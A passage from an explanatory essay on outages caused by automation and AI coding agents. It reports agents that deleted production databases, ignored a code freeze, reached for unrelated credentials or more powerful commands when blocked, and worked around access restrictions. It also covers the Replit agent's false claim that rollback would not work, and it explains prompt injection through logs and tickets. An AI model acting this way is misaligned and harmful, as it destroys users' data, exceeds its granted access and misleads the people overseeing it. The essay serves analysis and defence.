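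4. A finally reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. It does not repeat its check.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old. Plan 100 is now the plan in use, so the DNS record for the address becomes empty.
6. With the active plan missing, no Enactor can apply a new one, and engineers have to repair the record by hand.

Each Enactor followed a reasonable rule, and all of them had the same goal, unlike the power and performance managers in IBM's experiments. AWS ran several Enactors only to make the system more reliable. The check in step 1 would have been enough if nothing else had changed while A was working. Repeating it immediately before each update, or refusing to delete a plan in use, would probably have prevented the outage.

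### Nearly twelve more hours of recovery

Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the DNS records as the cause and had restored them after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, because other automatic systems had trouble recovering.

The first was the system that manages the physical machines behind EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers. It holds a lease on every machine and needs DynamoDB to renew each lease every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases expired. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that renewals timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming requests, restarted selected machines, and had all the leases back at 5:28 a.m. The agents in the SREGym benchmark failed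 to diagnose overloads of this kind.

New servers could then start, but their network settings arrived late. The software that checks the health of AWS's load balancers tested these servers too early, so they failed one check and passed the next. The software repeatedly removed them from service and put them back. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 engineers switched the automatic failover off, and the connection errors stopped.

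The outage affected services outside Amazon, including the messaging service Signal, which was down for hours according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS's account mentions no LLM agent. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault, and planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover. These changes repair particular loops, which is the usual approach when there is no general theory of how loops interact.

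### A code freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database. He had declared a code freeze, a period without changes. According to SFist (2025), the agent had also disregarded an instruction to show every proposed change before making it. Both limits existed only as text for the model to read, and the agent still had access to the live data.

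When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway. If he had believed the false answer, it could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent.

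Screenshots of the agent's statement that it had "panicked" spread widely, but the statement is poor evidence of the cause, and Replit's remedies didn't depend on it. The model wrote it afterward, in response to an angry customer's questions, and no evidence links it to the computation that produced the delete command.

### The wrong state file

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev, is a much better record of a similar accident in February 2026. Grigorev runs online courses and was moving another website to AWS with Claude Code's help. He used Terraform, a conventional tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists everything it manages in a state file.

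1. The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Terraform therefore found no existing resources and began creating them all again. He noticed and stopped it.
2. He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and it started doing so with AWS's command-line tool.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the live course platform.
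4. The agent could not finish the deletions as planned. It switched to Terraform's "destroy" command, reasoning that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly.
5. Terraform deleted everything in the state file, including the database, the network and the servers. The automatic backups went too.

Grigorev was watching and let the command run because the argument "looked logical". AWS's support staff found a backup that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. The incident began with a setup mistake on a new laptop, which Fortune (2026) gave as the cause, but that mistake alone had only created duplicates. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

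### A token for domain names

Two months later, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database, as its founder Jer Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test environment when it hit a login credential mismatch, according to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). It searched for another credential, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

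Crane had created the token to manage domain names. He complains, in a passage quoted by The Daily WTF, that Railway never warned him the token could also delete data. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, does not name the customer but largely concedes the point. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its process for creating a token did not make that choice obvious. Railway also delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but only if they were made through the dashboard. Deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to the API.

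Abdelwahab argues that agents are also worse than people at handling their own mistakes, because a person stops and asks for help while an agent tends to keep going. He offers no data, and people don't always stop. In IBM's field study, Christine and Mike kept trying to delete a table that did not exist.

### Did Kiro cause an outage?

The dispute over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is mainly about blame. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention and a 13-hour interruption at AWS followed. The agent had decided to "delete and recreate" the system it was working on, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS never released its internal report. The newspaper relied on four unnamed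 people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and one of them called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal within a day or so. It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted AWS about it. It attributed the interruption to a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Earlier, it had told the newspaper only that the second incident had no impact on a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if a second incident happened somewhere less visible.

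Amazon called the involvement of an AI tool a coincidence, because any tool or person with the same access could have done the same thing. Gizmodo replied that although a person could have done it, an agent did. The permissions made the deletion possible, and Amazon was right to fix them, but they don't explain why the agent chose to delete a system it was supposed to repair. To show that the agent made the outage more likely, someone would need to know how often engineers with the same access and the same problem would have chosen deletion, and nobody has published that.

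According to the Financial Times, the engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval but did not in this case. AWS's safeguards for people therefore did not automatically cover an agent using a person's permissions. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access.

In March, Amazon disclosed a later case in which an engineer in its retail business followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool took no action itself, and Amazon insisted that the cause of the resulting outage was unrelated to AI, since its systems had let an engineer's mistake spread too far. But an agent with read-only access can evidently contribute to an outage if someone acts on its advice.

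### Finding a way around

When conventional automation meets an obstacle, it usually stops with an error or retries the same action. Grigorev's agent instead switched to a more powerful command, and the PocketOS agent looked for another credential. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases of the same tendency. Claude worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and around limits in its web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

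Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders can't check that judgment because it withheld details that might expose weaknesses in other organizations' systems. The company still cut live web access for its internal evaluations as a precaution (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

This persistence is hard to separate from what makes agents useful. An agent that can write repairs outside a fixed catalogue can also find workarounds that its operators didn't anticipate. When a command fails, operators therefore have to assume that the agent may try everything else its credentials allow.

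### Old failures and new ones

Much of the damage in these cases came from conditions that would have made an ordinary script just as dangerous.

| Case | Access wider than the job needed | How the system recovered |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Clean-up could delete the plan in use | Engineers repaired the record by hand |
| Replit | Agent in development could change live data | Customer used a rollback the agent had ruled out |
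| Grigorev | Agent could delete everything in the state file | AWS found a hidden backup |
| PocketOS | Token for domain names could delete storage | Railway recovered the data |
| Kiro | Engineer's role was broader than expected | Not published; reportedly took 13 hours |

The remedies are also old: narrower permissions, delayed deletion, backups that survive the loss of the original, and a limit on how much one action can affect. They work whether the mistake comes from a person, a script or a model. The command that destroyed Grigorev's database also deleted its automatic backups, which shows why backups need to survive the loss of the original.

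Acting on a false belief is also partly an old failure. Enactor A relied on a check that had since gone out of date, and Grigorev's agent relied on a similar assumption about the state file. A's assumption was part of the program, so AWS could find it and correct every copy, whereas the agent formed its assumption during one conversation, from files and messages that will never occur in quite that combination again. Unlike a script, the agent also gave a plausible argument for the wrong command, which persuaded the person who could have stopped it.

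The race between the Enactors was rare, but the same events in the same order would produce the same result, so engineers can recreate it and test a fix. An LLM agent, however, may act differently from one run to the next even when nothing around it has changed. In a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, three runs in a row would include no such actions about half the time. The test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary operations.

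### Hostile text in logs and tickets

An operator's agent reads a lot of text that outsiders can influence, such as support tickets from customers and logs of what visitors send to a website. An attacker can plant instructions in this text, a technique called prompt injection, to make the agent use its legitimate access on the attacker's behalf. The attacker doesn't need to break into the system.

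Older software has had related flaws. In 2021 a defect in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, let outsiders take control of servers through text that the servers were only supposed to log. That defect was in specific code, so a patch could remove it. A language model, however, receives instructions and evidence as the same kind of input, with no firm boundary between them. Training makes the model less likely to follow hostile text but doesn't guarantee that it never will.

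This is why AWS at first kept its operations agent from altering resources, and why limits outside the model matter more against attacks than against mistakes. An attacker will aim for the most damaging action the agent can perform, whereas what a mistake damages is a matter of chance. Human approval helps less than it seems to if the approver sees only the agent's summary, since the hostile text may have shaped that too. None of the damaging incidents described here is known to have started with such an attack.

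### The missing denominators

The Replit, Grigorev, PocketOS and Kiro incidents show how agents can fail, but not how often. To calculate a failure rate, we would also need to know how many times agents did similar work without harm, and none of the accounts includes that number. They also leave out the human errors that agents prevented. Before Grigorev's accident, Claude Code had advised him to keep the new website's setup separate from the course platform's, but he declined to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. If he had followed the advice, the platform would probably have survived, and there would have been no incident to report.

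The incidents that become public are an unrepresentative selection. AWS promises a public report only when an event has a broad and significant impact. The Kiro incident did not, and it became known through unnamed employees. The Replit and PocketOS cases became known because the customers were angry and had an audience. Public databases collect whatever the press has covered, and can add errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which has a machine-written summary, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back.

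Even a company searching its own records can miss incidents. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In most of those transcripts, the model had no chance to break into anything, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate.

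No published data seem to compare incidents caused by people, fixed automation and agents doing the same work. Ganek and Corbi's old estimate was that operator error caused 40 percent of outages, but that share depends on how much of the work operators did. Amazon said in March that only one of its recent retail outages involved AI tools, which likewise depends on how much of the work those tools did. DBA-Bench gave people and agents identical database faults to repair, and people did far better, but it didn't measure how often either group caused incidents.

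A company that only counted its incidents could also reach the wrong answer, because operators tend to give agents the safer work first. In this invented example, agents cause incidents twice as often as people do on both minor and risky changes.

| Who made the changes | Minor changes | Incidents | Risky changes | Incidents | Incidents per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 90 | 9.1 |
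| Agents | 9,000 | 18 | 1,000 | 20 | 3.8 |

Overall, the agents appear less than half as dangerous as the people. But if the company relied on this overall comparison and gave the agents all 10,000 risky changes, it should expect 200 incidents, compared with 100 if people made the changes.
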